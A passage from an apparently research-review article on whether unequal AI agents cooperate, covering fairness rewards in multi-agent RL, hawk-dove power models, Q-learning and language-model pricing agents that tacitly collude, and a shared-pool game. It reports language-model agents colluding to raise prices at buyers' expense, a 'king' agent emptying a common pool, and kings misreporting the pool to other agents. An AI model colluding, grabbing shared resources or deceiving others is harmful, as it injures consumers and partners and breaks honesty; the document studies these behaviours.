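N is the number of agents. The second version, social value orientation, turns the comparison into an angle:

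angle = arctan(others' average recent earnings / own recent earnings)

adjusted reward = reward − weight × |target angle − angle|

With a target of 45 degrees, the penalty is zero when the agent earns exactly as much as the others do on average.

Unequal agents can earn different amounts even when they all cooperate, so a gap in earnings is weaker evidence that someone is taking too much than it would be among identical agents. If all ten agents in Harvest pick one apple every ten steps, recent earnings settle at about 1.38 for high-reward agents and 0.46 for low-reward ones, ignoring fluctuations. Demir and colleagues set the envy weight at 3 and the guilt weight at 0.05 in this environment. With those weights, a low-reward agent would lose about 1.53 per step in penalties while earning 0.05 from apples, and a high-reward agent would lose only about 0.03 in penalties.

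In the experiment, the low-reward agents stopped moving and left the apples to the high-reward agents. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty. But picking more apples would have reduced the penalty under the formula, so standing still looks like a failure to learn.

Social value orientation produced higher returns in Harvest, but it also gave low-reward agents a reason to attack. In the same example, a low-reward agent's angle is about 19.7 degrees off target. An agent in time-out earns nothing, so after 25 steps its recent earnings have fallen by 94%. If the agent in time-out is a high earner, the low-reward agent's error falls to 15.9 degrees, compared with 18.5 degrees if it is another low earner. Among the trained agents, both types fired equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time in time-out. Demir and colleagues infer that low-reward agents were targeting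 them.

In Coins with unequal rewards, inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but social value orientation produced very little. The result for social value orientation is weak evidence that inequality reduces cooperation, because this method also did worse than inequity aversion in the equal version of Coins, even with its best settings.

### The two prisoners

The example of the prisoner whose earlier conviction adds five years to every sentence shows how a fairness reward can create a reason to defect. Demir and colleagues' remedy is the rescaling mentioned earlier, which here counts each prisoner's worst possible sentence as 0 and the best as 1. In the table, the second prisoner is the one with the conviction:

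| Outcome | Years served | Gap in years | Scaled scores | Scaled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 and 6 | 5 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0 |
| Only the first defects | 0 and 8 | 8 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Only the second defects | 3 and 5 | 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Both defect | 2 and 7 | 5 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0 |

The prisoners' sentences are most equal when the first cooperates and the second defects. Suppose both prisoners are inequity-averse, with envy and guilt weights of 0.5. If the first cooperates, the second gains 2.5 by defecting, compared with 1 without inequity aversion. The first, who always serves less time, does better by cooperating whatever the second does. The only equilibrium is therefore for the first to cooperate and the second to defect, so they serve 3 and 5 years. If both had cooperated, they would have served 1 and 6 years, a smaller total.

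Scaling removes the gap when both cooperate. With the same weights, defecting on a cooperator now scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, less than the 0.67 from mutual cooperation, so neither prisoner gains by defecting first. Any guilt weight above a third has this effect. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a prisoner whose partner defects does worse by cooperating than by defecting too.

### Repairing the comparison

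Simulated worlds don't come with a table of best and worst outcomes, so Demir and colleagues estimate each agent's range from its experience:

scaled earnings = (recent earnings − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

The second change is a multiplier that gives the fairness term more weight for agents with more influence. For inequity aversion in Harvest, it was 6 for high-reward and wide-beam agents and 4 for the rest. The third change lets agents work without constant access to everyone's rewards. Each agent learns the scaled earnings of the agents it can see, and requests their latest estimates for the agents it cannot see.

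With these changes, both agents in Coins with unequal rewards learned to collect only their own coins under inequity aversion, and they learned faster than with the original method. In Harvest, low-reward agents became active again under inequity aversion, and under social value orientation they stopped singling out high earners. The original inequity aversion had widened the gap between agents with wide and standard beams, but the modified version closed it and reduced the fighting. Inequality had made a method that worked among equals less effective, and measuring fairness differently restored much of the cooperation.

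The experiments tested the three changes together, so they don't show how much each contributed. The multipliers also don't follow a simple rule. In the biased-spawning version of Coins, the agent with the special ability had a multiplier of 8 under inequity aversion, and the standard agent had 13.5. Estimating the range from experience could also mislead an agent that others have exploited from the start. It may never have earned much, so its low earnings could look close to the best it can do.

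The main limitation of this result as evidence about power is that the designer imposes the fairness term. High-reward agents hold back because the term subtracts points when they get ahead, and they cannot remove it. Plain learners, which pursued only their own reward, defected. The result shows how one designer can get unequal agents to cooperate, but it gives no reason to expect a self-interested strong agent, or its owner, to adopt the fairness term.

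Separate designers could also choose different standards of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two players can coordinate on payoffs of 4 and 1 or of 2 and 2, and get nothing if they choose differently. A designer who wants the largest total would choose the first outcome, and one who wants the best result for the worse-off player would choose the second. One who wants to maximise the product of the players' average payoffs would have them toss a coin between the two. In equal games, all three standards lead to the same outcome if the players can toss a coin.

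Stastny and colleagues also built an unequal coin game in which one agent gains more from the coins that the two must collect together. An agent trained to maximise total reward expects its partner to help collect every shared coin, while one trained to care about equality expects the agent that gains less to take some private coins without being punished. Each can mistake the other's idea of fairness for defection. Agents trained on different standards often failed to cooperate, and did better when they could switch between standards. However, an agent that accepts more standards is easier to exploit, because its partner can insist on whichever standard benefits the partner most.

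### Building in reciprocity

Each of Morri and colleagues' agents predicts how its partner will respond to an action, then adds its own Q-value to the one it would have in its partner's place. The agents do not compare earnings. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. When the two Q-values have equal weight and the partner cooperates, cooperating scores 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting scores 4 + 0 = 4.

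This rule alone is easy to exploit. Against a selfish PPO learner, the cooperative agent earned 0.7 per round and the PPO learner 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore added a form of tit-for-tat. When the partner's moves fall far enough short of what the agent expected from a cooperator, the agent spends a set number of steps following a policy that also tries to lower the partner's payoff. The PPO learner then learned to cooperate, and the pair earned 5.99 out of a possible 6.

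Two agents with the cooperative rule also reached full cooperation when one of them had different payoffs: 9 for defecting on a cooperator, 7 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −4 for cooperating alone. This was a mild test, because the agent that earned more from cooperation also had more to lose if it ended. By the condition for permanent retaliation, the agent with the new payoffs needs a δ of only 0.18, compared with 0.33 for the agent with the original payoffs.

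A strong agent with little to gain from its partner would be a harder test of Morri and colleagues' method. The method uses an agent's own Q-values to judge what its partner wants, which works if both rank the four outcomes in the same order. An agent strong enough to prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation would rank them differently. They also tested the switching agent against a selfish learner only in games with equal payoffs, so we don't know whether a weak agent could discipline a strong one this way.

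Sometimes the weak cannot repay the strong directly. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) studies groups whose members can only help each other in a circle: A can help B, B can help C, and C can help A. Tit-for-tat fails in these groups because B has nothing to give A. The paper's agents instead track who is helping whom across the group. They did better than selfish agents, though they did not always identify the possible circles correctly. A circle could give a strong agent a reason to help a weak one, but only if the strong agent needs something from someone the weak agent can help, directly or through others.

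### Raising the power gap step by step

Apart from the work on pricing algorithms, few studies of trained agents vary strength by degrees. Demir and colleagues compared fixed types whose rewards differed by at most three to one, and Morri and colleagues used one unequal set of payoffs per game. Even *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026), a large benchmark of twenty environments that mix cooperation and competition, gives each environment its own set of values for how much the agents depend on each other. There is therefore little direct evidence about how large a gap would end cooperation between neural-network learners.

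Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the Bullies*, did vary the power gap by degrees, using much simpler learners in a game of conflict over a resource. Two agents meet, and each plays hawk (fight) or dove (give way). When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 1 and the dove gets 0.4. Two doves get 0.6 each. When two hawks meet, the higher-ranked agent gets f, the power parameter, and the other gets nothing. f ranges from 0, where rank makes no difference, to 1, where the higher-ranked agent gets the full prize even if the other fights.

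A hawk and a dove together earn more than two doves, so the best arrangement is a convention for who gives way. In every round, each of 20 agents visits another. If visitors always play hawk and hosts always play dove, nobody fights, and each agent averages 0.7 per meeting across its turns as visitor and host. The reverse convention works equally well. Foley and colleagues count following such a convention as cooperation.

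The agents learn by reinforcing options that have earned rewards. Each agent keeps a weight for every option and usually picks options with probability proportional to their weights. After a round, it reduces all the weights by 1% and adds the payoff to the weight of the option it used. If hawk and dove both start at 1 and hawk earns 1, the weights become 1.99 and 0.99, and the chance of playing hawk rises from 50% to about 67%. Agents keep separate weights for visiting and hosting.

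With random partners, a convention formed and every agent kept to it as long as f was below 0.4. Above 0.4, the top-ranked agent does better by playing hawk even against another hawk, since fighting yields f and giving way yields only 0.4. That agent became a bully, playing hawk both as visitor and as host. The number of bullies grew with f, but most of the others kept to the convention until f reached about 0.7. The convention then collapsed, and the top half of the ranks always played hawk while the bottom half always played dove.

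At f = 0.7, the payoffs imply an average of about 0.49 per meeting for the bottom half and 0.69 for the top half. The top half earns slightly less than the 0.7 it would have earned under the convention, because its members fight each other. Only the highest-ranked agents earn more than 0.7, with the top agent averaging about 0.86. The weaker agents keep giving way because they would earn even less by fighting.

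### Choosing partners

Foley and colleagues then also let the agents learn whom to visit. Bullies still first appeared at f = 0.4, but the convention survived at every level of power. Agents learned to visit those they outranked and to avoid the homes of bullies. The share of agents that always played hawk peaked at about 20% near f = 0.7 and fell to about 15% at f = 0.9.

Low-ranked agents attracted the most visitors and earned more than high-ranked ones. A bully without visitors earns about 1 per round from its own visit, while the average agent under the convention earns 1.4 from one visit and one turn as host. This result depends on the host still earning 0.4 when it gives way to a visitor. If a bully's visit left the host worse off than no visit, attracting visitors would be a burden, and because hosts could not refuse visitors, avoiding the bully's home would not protect them.

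Partner choice also helps equal learners cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), selfish Q-learners learned to cooperate when they could see each other's past behaviour and choose whom to play. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) notes that agents whose reputations others prefer get to play more often, which rewards the behaviour that earned those reputations.

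Russell and colleagues derive a condition for this to work. In their model, cooperating gives the partner b and costs the agent c. A pair stays together only if both cooperated, and otherwise the learner gets a new partner. In episodes of two rounds, cooperation increases if

b × variance > 2c

where the variance measures how much the agents differ in their probability of cooperating. If all are alike, a new partner is no better than the old one, and losing a good partner costs nothing. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 1/4, so b must be more than eight times c. Longer episodes relax this requirement because a good partnership then pays for longer. Even so, the population does not reach full cooperation in the version of the model that follows average behaviour.

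Leaving a bad partner is a threat only if better ones exist. There are none if a single strong agent controls something everyone needs, or if all the strong agents behave alike.

### When winners gain power

In their last model, Foley and colleagues recalculated the ranks every 1,000 rounds from the agents' accumulated payoffs, so past winnings gave an agent more power. When f was above 0.4, agents rose and fell in rank in cycles. An agent with many visitors accumulated payoffs and rose. It then started playing hawk as a host, its visitors learned to stay away, and its payoffs and rank fell until it went back to giving way. Over a long run, every agent spent a similar amount of time at each rank, so lasting inequality disappeared.

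The cycles led to some fights because agents did not know each other's current rank and found out who had become a bully by fighting. About 11% of meetings were fights between two hawks, compared with 31% when partners were random and ranks fixed. The cycles were shorter when f was higher, because strong agents turned aggressive and lost their visitors sooner. When agents were slow to change partners, a cycle could last longer than the whole simulation of a million rounds, and a leader could stay on top throughout.

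Bullies lost power in this model because their rank depended on their payoffs, which came partly from other agents' visits. When Foley and colleagues fixed the ranks in advance, avoiding a bully reduced its payoffs but not its power.

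## Why do pricing algorithms collude even when one firm is far more efficient?

Q-learners in simulated markets learn to cooperate, even though they are simpler than the plain Q-learners that never did so in Coins and Harvest. They keep cooperating as one firm becomes far more efficient than the other, which is the strongest evidence against the view that inequality ends cooperation. The firms cooperate by holding back output or keeping prices high, at buyers' expense. Economists call this tacit collusion when the firms do it without communicating.

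### A market with two unequal firms

Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025), in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learning firms choose how much to produce each round. The price is 91 minus their total output. In the first market, each unit costs either firm 19. If the firms compete, each produces 24, the price is 43 and each earns 576. If each produces 18, the price rises to 55 and each earns 648. But a firm whose rival produces 18 can earn 729 by producing 27, which leaves the rival with 486. Under permanent retaliation, cooperation at 18 each therefore requires a δ of at least (729 − 648)/(729 − 576), or 0.53.

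The researchers then widened the gap in six steps, each time lowering one firm's unit cost by 3 and raising the other's by 3. The table shows three of the seven markets, with the efficient firm first:

| Unit costs | Output under competition | Profits under competition | Output with the largest joint profit | Largest joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 and 19 | 24 and 24 | 576 and 576 | 36 | 1,296 |
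| 10 and 28 | 33 and 15 | 1,089 and 225 | 40.5 | 1,640 |
| 1 and 37 | 42 and 6 | 1,764 and 36 | 45 | 2,025 |

Competition here means the Nash equilibrium of a single round, where total output is 48 in every market. When costs differ, joint profit is highest only when the inefficient firm shuts down. Because the firms cannot pay each other, the inefficient firm would then earn nothing, so it has no reason to agree.

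Each learner saw what both firms had produced in the last round and chose an output from 0 to 45 in steps of 3. Random moves became rarer over time, and training continued until each firm's best action in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Martin and colleagues ran each market 1,000 times.

Total output was close to 40 in every market, well below the competitive level of 48, and rose slightly as the firms became less equal. At an output of 40, buyers pay 51 per unit instead of the 43 they would pay at the competitive level. According to Martin and colleagues, profits were always on or near the frontier, where neither firm can earn more unless the other earns less.

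### How the firms divide the gain

Martin and colleagues compared the results with eight theoretical predictions. The best overall was equal relative gains, a bargaining rule that Roth and Malouf proposed in 1979. Each firm has a fallback, the profit it would get without an agreement, and the firms choose the point on the frontier where

efficient firm's profit / its fallback = inefficient firm's profit / its fallback

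The prediction depends on which profit is used as the fallback. In the market with costs of 10 and 28, if the fallback is the competitive profit, each firm is predicted to gain about 11%, for profits of 1,206 and 249. The fallback could also be the reservation value, which here is the most a firm can earn when its rival produces the maximum of 45. The reservation values are 324 and 81, a ratio of four to one, so the firms would earn 1,144 and 286. That is 5% more than the competitive profit for the efficient firm and 27% more for the inefficient one.

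Reservation values predicted total profits much better, with an average squared error about a seventh as large. Both versions predicted somewhat less output than the algorithms produced.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learners set prices for products that were not perfect substitutes. When both firms had a cost of 1, they captured 85% of the possible profit gain over competition. When one firm's cost fell to 0.25, they still captured 71%. The less efficient firm did relatively well, with a ratio of actual to competitive profit 1.44 times that of the efficient firm.

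Calvano and colleagues argue that inequality led the algorithms to an arrangement that fell short of the maximum total profit, but did not make it harder for them to coordinate. Maximizing total profit would require the efficient firm to expand and the inefficient one to contract. In both studies, greater efficiency brought a firm higher profits but not a larger relative gain from cooperation.

### Whether the algorithms reciprocate

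High profits alone don't show reciprocity, since two learners might have stopped exploring before either discovered that producing more would raise its profit. Martin and colleagues ran two tests of this. In one, they removed the learners' memory of the last round, which made retaliation impossible. Output and profits were then very close to competitive levels at every degree of inequality.

The other test made one firm deviate for a single round after both had finished learning, choosing the output that was most profitable in that round. Both firms then followed their learned strategies for 40 rounds. In more than 60% of runs, these strategies deterred cheating, because the rival's response would have cost either firm more than it gained by deviating. In the others, at least one firm would have gained, and the efficient firm would have done so in about 15% of all runs.

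*Learning to Charge More* (2025) analyses when Q-learning firms lock in prices above the competitive level, and shows that the same argument applies to the competitive price. Which price the firms end up with depends on what they happened to try while learning, not on which is better for both.

The algorithms also learn behavior specific to their partner. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained algorithms with new partners, the share of the possible gain they captured fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

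People collude less successfully than algorithms when firms have unequal costs. In *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly* (Fischer and Normann, 2018), participants with unequal costs essentially played the competitive equilibrium when they could not communicate. When they could, the inefficient firms gained at the expense of the efficient ones. Efficient firms earned more when their players had won the role in a contest than when it had been assigned at random, which suggests that ideas about who deserves what affected the division of profits. Q-learners have no such ideas to disagree about, and they have hundreds of thousands of rounds to find an arrangement, far more than any laboratory participant.

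### How much cooperation is left at the widest gap

Cooperation held up less well when measured by the firms' total profit than by their output. With equal costs, they earned about 1,275 together, which is 85% of the way from the competitive total of 1,152 to the maximum of 1,296. With costs of 1 and 37, they earned about 1,800. They would have earned 42² + 6² = 1,800 by competing, so the joint gain from cooperation had almost disappeared.

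Martin and colleagues nevertheless report that both firms earned well above competition at every level of inequality. The two statements are hard to reconcile. If both firms earned more than under competition and were on the frontier, their combined profit would be at least 1,830. The bargaining rule that best predicts total profits puts the efficient firm's profit in this market at 1,751 and the inefficient firm's at 70, compared with 1,764 and 36 under competition. Most likely, the efficient firm gained nothing or lost a little, while the inefficient one roughly doubled a very small profit. Buyers still paid more than under competition.

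This results partly from how the researchers widened the gap. In a second set of markets, they kept the efficient firm's cost at 19 and raised only the other firm's, so even at the widest gap the inefficient firm would supply 12 of 42 units under competition. Output again stayed well below the competitive level, and profits were again on the frontier.

The limit on output also protected the weak firm. If the efficient firm in the most unequal market produced 54 units, the price would fall to 37, the rival's unit cost, and the rival could do no better than shut down. The efficient firm would then earn 1,944. It could earn at most about 1,873 from any arrangement that left the rival as well off as under competition, so it would do better to drive the rival out than to cooperate. The learners could not discover this because they could produce at most 45 units.

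The firms differed only in cost. Both had a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95, so neither learned faster or was more patient. The result shows that cooperation can survive a large difference in efficiency between equally capable learners.

### When the algorithms themselves differ

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) studies two Q-learners that set prices, where the one with the lower price makes all the sales. The learners can differ in their learning rate, rate of random exploration and discount factor. The paper simulates a million pairs of these settings to find which ones a designer would choose to maximise its own profit.

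When designers competed, the only equilibrium was for both to choose the same settings, including a discount factor of 0.22, and profits were only slightly above the competitive level. Letting exploration fade over time, as Martin and colleagues did, was not a best choice for either designer when profits during learning counted. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that strong collusion requires designers to coordinate their settings. If so, cooperation may have survived in the market with unequal costs partly because the algorithms there shared the same settings.

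The pairs of learners with the highest profits all had unequal settings. One learned fast, explored often and gave future profits a lot of weight, while the other learned slowly, explored little and gave future profits little weight. The slow learner earned more, so the faster learner is not always the stronger one. In some pairs, the slow learner had learned to exploit the other's random prices, so these profits are not good evidence of reciprocity.

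*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for simpler algorithms that always end up at the competitive price. A firm that moves faster towards a low price takes sales from its rival on the way. In some markets this slows the rival's adjustment and prolongs the advantage, but in others it speeds up the rival's adjustment.

Language models also collude when they set prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several inequalities between them. Most of the agents ran on a small open model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers made an agent patient or short-sighted by stating a discount factor of 0.95 or 0 in its instructions. Prices counted as settled once they had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

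| Pair | Price above competition | Rounds to settle | Price above competition with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% | 195 | 57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% | 141 | 36% |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | 7% | 151 | 42% |
| 32 billion parameters against 14 billion | 21% | 458 | – |
| Language model against Q-learner | 2–8% | never | – |

Unequal patience roughly halved the price increase. In theory, one short-sighted seller should have been enough to remove it.

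Unequal information matters because a firm cannot punish cheating it does not notice. If a rival detects cheating with probability ρ, the condition for permanent retaliation becomes

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + ρ(R − P))

With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the discount factor δ needed to sustain cooperation is 0.50 when defection is certain to be detected and 0.80 when the probability of detection, ρ, is a quarter. The better-informed firm has the higher threshold because its partner is less able to detect a defection. In a run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the uninformed agent held its price at $1.60, and the informed agent learned this and settled at $1.55.

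The difference in model size barely changed the price, though the agents took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one gradually followed, and then the larger model priced slightly below the smaller one to win more sales. This is some evidence that cooperation survives differences in skill, but the larger model had only a little over twice as many parameters, and each could still undercut the other at any time.

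Models from different companies can also collude. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in each market and gave them the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning at the lowest setting. Four Claude sellers captured 79% of the possible gain over competition and four Gemini sellers captured 72%, but a market with two of each captured 92%. Four GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted so high that buyers left. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. The market with one seller of each kind captured only 2% of the gain, but this drop is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of mixtures tested.

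In the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini opened at the highest price and helped keep prices up, but the others priced a little below it and took more of the sales. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini cut its price in response to only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude in response to 18%. Retaliation therefore did less to keep prices high in these markets than it did among the Q-learners with memory, and a seller willing to undercut could profit from the others' restraint.

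### When one firm can react faster

Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) found in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* that Q-learners colluded less when they changed their prices at separate random times, especially if they had no memory of earlier prices.

A firm that always reacts faster than its rival can make undercutting unprofitable for the rival, even if the rival cares only about current profit. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) analyses this case, in which one firm's algorithm responds to the rival's price within the period, while the rival can change its price only at the start of each period. Suppose that the firms face the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the slow firm sets its price once a day, and the fast firm can respond after a quarter of the day. If the slow firm undercuts, it earns at a rate of 5 for a quarter of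 the day and 1 for the rest, an average of 2. If it keeps its price high, it earns 3. The slow firm therefore cooperates, and would do so as long as the fast firm responded within half a day.

The fast firm could still cheat in reply, like the long-lived player discussed earlier. To be trusted, it also has to commit to a strategy, which it can do by running an algorithm it rarely changes.

With both advantages, the fast firm can pick the prices that maximise its own profit while leaving the slow firm just willing to comply, much as an extortioner does. Brown and MacKay show that the fast firm can earn more than its share of the profits from full collusion, and that buyers can end up worse off than if the two firms had colluded. The slow firm does not need to understand the threat. In simulations from a later version of their paper, a rival that learned its prices from experience quickly converged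 to the same outcome.

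## Do language-model agents share a resource when one of them can take everything?

In the pricing experiments, a firm could undercut its rival but could not destroy the market they both profited from. In Borah's game, four language-model agents draw from one pool of money, and in some versions the last agent to move can empty it permanently.

### The game over twelve rounds

As described earlier, the pool holds at most $120, doubles after each round and is gone if less than 12 remains. An agent's payoff is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what all four leave. The agents know that a game lasts at most 12 rounds. Borah compared four versions:

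- **Equals:** all four agents choose at the same time.
- **Boss:** three workers choose before the boss, who has the same $30 limit as they do.
- **King:** three peasants choose before the king, who has no limit.
- **Misreporting king:** the king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose. Only the king sees the true figure.

Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each version. All four agents in a game ran on the same model. Borah also recorded what share of the remaining pool the dominant agent took. A run counts as surviving if the pool lasts until round 12.

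Borah's efficiency measure compares the total taken with $720, the most that a full pool can replace in twelve rounds. The measure is a poor guide to welfare because every dollar taken lowers the four agents' combined payoff by two thirds of a dollar. Each agent would earn 30 per round if nobody took anything, and 20 if each took 15. Equal GPT-5 agents had a perfect efficiency score and earned 925 in total. Equal GPT-4o agents scored 0.81 but earned 1,052, because they took less.

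### How often the pool lasted

The table shows how many of the five runs survived, and how long the pool lasted on average under a truthful king:

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | Misreporting king | Rounds under a king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11.4 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
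| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| All runs | 52 of 55 | 36 of 55 | 15 of 55 | 7 of 55 | 5.0 |

On average, the survival rate was 34.5% lower under a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower under a king and 87.3% lower under a king who misreported. But few models were close to the average. Under a truthful king, two models survived every time and seven never did.

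GPT-5 agents survived every run under a boss and none under a king. Under the boss, the workers took about $9 each and the boss about $30, which left enough for the pool to refill. The boss then earned 25.75 per round and each worker 18.75. If everyone took 30 in the last round, the boss would have finished with about 293 and each worker with 216, which fits the reported total of 942. Cooperation therefore continued under the boss, though the workers earned somewhat less than equal GPT-5 agents, who earned about 231 each. Under a king, the four agents averaged only 46 each.

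GPT-4o agents also kept cooperating when one of them was king. Their total payoff was 953. If the three peasants earned equal amounts, the equality score implies about 275 for the king and 225 for each peasant. GPT-4o agents with equal power earned 263 each, so by this estimate the king gained about 12 and each peasant lost about 38.

### What a king gains by taking everything

In the single round worked out earlier, where the peasants take 15 each, a king earns 25 by taking everything and 20 by taking only 15. Over twelve rounds, taking everything at the start gains the king 5 now and costs it 20 in every later round. The table compares several plans over the whole game:

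| Each peasant takes | King's plan | King's total | Each peasant's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Take everything in round 1 | 25 | 5 |
| 15 | Take 15 in every round | 240 | 240 |
| 15 | Take 15 for 11 rounds, then everything | 245 | 225 |
| 9 | Take everything in round 1 | 31 | 3 |
| 9 | Take 33 for 11 rounds, then everything | 317 | 201 |

The payoffs for Gemma 3 match the fourth row exactly. Its peasants took 9 each, and its king emptied the pool in the first round by taking the other 93. This was a short-sighted way to exploit such restrained peasants, because the king could have earned about ten times as much by taking much more than they did in every round.

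Under the earlier condition for permanent retaliation, a king needs little patience to cooperate. With T = 25, R = 20 and P = 0, the required δ is only 0.20. The king can take the others' share, but it cannot make an empty pool regrow, so it would lose all of its future income by emptying the pool. In the earlier models, cooperation failed when the strong player had little to lose, but here most language models acting as king, or as its peasants, ruined the pool even though the king had a great deal to lose.

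In the surviving runs, the king held back until the last round, as a far-sighted king would. The GPT-4o king took about $15 in round 11 and about $75 in round 12, and wrote that it no longer needed to consider sustainability. Equal agents seem to have done something similar. Those running on Llama, Grok and Gemini earned exactly 920 in total, which is what four agents get if they take 15 each for 11 rounds and 30 each in the last. A run can therefore count as surviving even if it ends with an empty pool.

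Moving last can also be a disadvantage for a patient king. If the peasants take 18 each, 66 remains, and the king can take only 6 if the pool is to refill. The king then earns 17 and each peasant earns 21. Taking all 66 would earn it 22, but only once, so the king does better to accept the smaller share. This seems to have happened with Gemini. Its peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, while its king did so in only one of the twelve rounds, so the peasants probably earned more than the king.

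### Why the pool collapsed early

Borah identified three patterns in the models' written reasoning. In one game, a GPT-4o-mini king took $72 of the $78 left in the pool. It calculated its payoff for that round correctly but ignored that leaving $6 would destroy the pool.

With Llama, the agents intended to take moderate amounts but did not adjust as the pool shrank. In the first round the peasants took 15 each and the king took 60, so the pool regrew only to 30. The peasants then took 9 each, which would have been modest with a full pool but together was almost all of the 30.

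The third pattern began with peasants running on o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, who often took as much as they could because they expected the king to take whatever they left. This can deplete the pool even if the king takes nothing. If each peasant takes 30, only 30 remains, and the pool regrows only to 60.

Borah gives this as the main cause of GPT-5's failures. In the first round, the GPT-5 king took $25.80 on average, while the GPT-5 boss usually took about $30, so the difference between boss and king did not begin with the king taking more.

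One o4-mini peasant argued that because everyone would take the maximum in the last round, they would also do so in every earlier round. That reasoning works in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end, but it does not carry over directly to a pool that regrows. Suppose everyone will take 30 in round 12, and the king finds 60 left in round 11. The king gets 20 by taking it all, but gets 15 now and another 10 in round 12 by leaving it, and so has a selfish reason to leave it.

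The models could often solve such problems when Borah asked about them separately, but this did not ensure that they used the answers during play. All six models tested chose the better long-term plan in 92% to 96% of questions. GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount every time when asked, yet it emptied the pool in the first round of every game with a truthful king.

Across the eleven models, the share of the remaining pool that the dominant agent took correlated at −0.86 with how long the pool lasted. Borah concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the pool. The correlation weakly supports this, because it partly follows from how the two quantities are defined. A king that takes everything in round 1 has a rate of 100% and a short game. If three peasants take 30 each and the king takes the last 30, the king's rate is also 100%, although it took no more than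 anyone else.

The comparison between boss and king is better evidence because they differ mainly in how much the last agent may take. Borah matched 30 pairs of runs across six models. The pool lasted longer under the boss in 22 pairs, equally long in seven, and for less time in one. Limiting what the boss can take restrains a greedy boss and gives workers less reason to take money first.

### When the king can lie

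In the six models that Borah examined for this, misreporting kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated the pool, which gave the peasants a reason to take less. But the instructions told the king that its figure did not have to be true, and warned the peasants that it might be false. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether these models would lie without being told that they could.

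Lying mainly changed how the agents divided the money, making payoffs clearly less equal. In those six models, the pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average under a misreporting king and 4.5 under a truthful one, a difference that could be due to chance. The most unequal split came from Grok 4.1, one of the other five models, where the payoffs imply that the king took all $120 in the first round and the peasants took nothing.

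Some kings lied without taking more for themselves. In one game, an o3 king announced that the pool held $80 when it actually held $120, then took nothing so that the pool could refill.

### Would newer models do better?

Borah ran each version only five times and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Several models then produced identical results in all five runs, so those runs gave little more information than one would have. Not every model can have run at zero, since Lee reports that GPT-5 models accept only a temperature of 1. At temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, GPT-4o survived four of five runs under a king, and GPT-4o-mini still survived none. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made no clear difference to either model.

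The agents could not talk, punish the king or replace it, and many of the models are now old. Later models are not reliably more cooperative. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash.

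Two later studies each put one agent in charge of a group, but the powers they gave it differed. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a shared fishery. Five agents wrote laws as short programs and normally passed them by majority vote. In one version, a "dictator" could pass laws alone, including laws that expelled members, but it had no right to take the whole catch.

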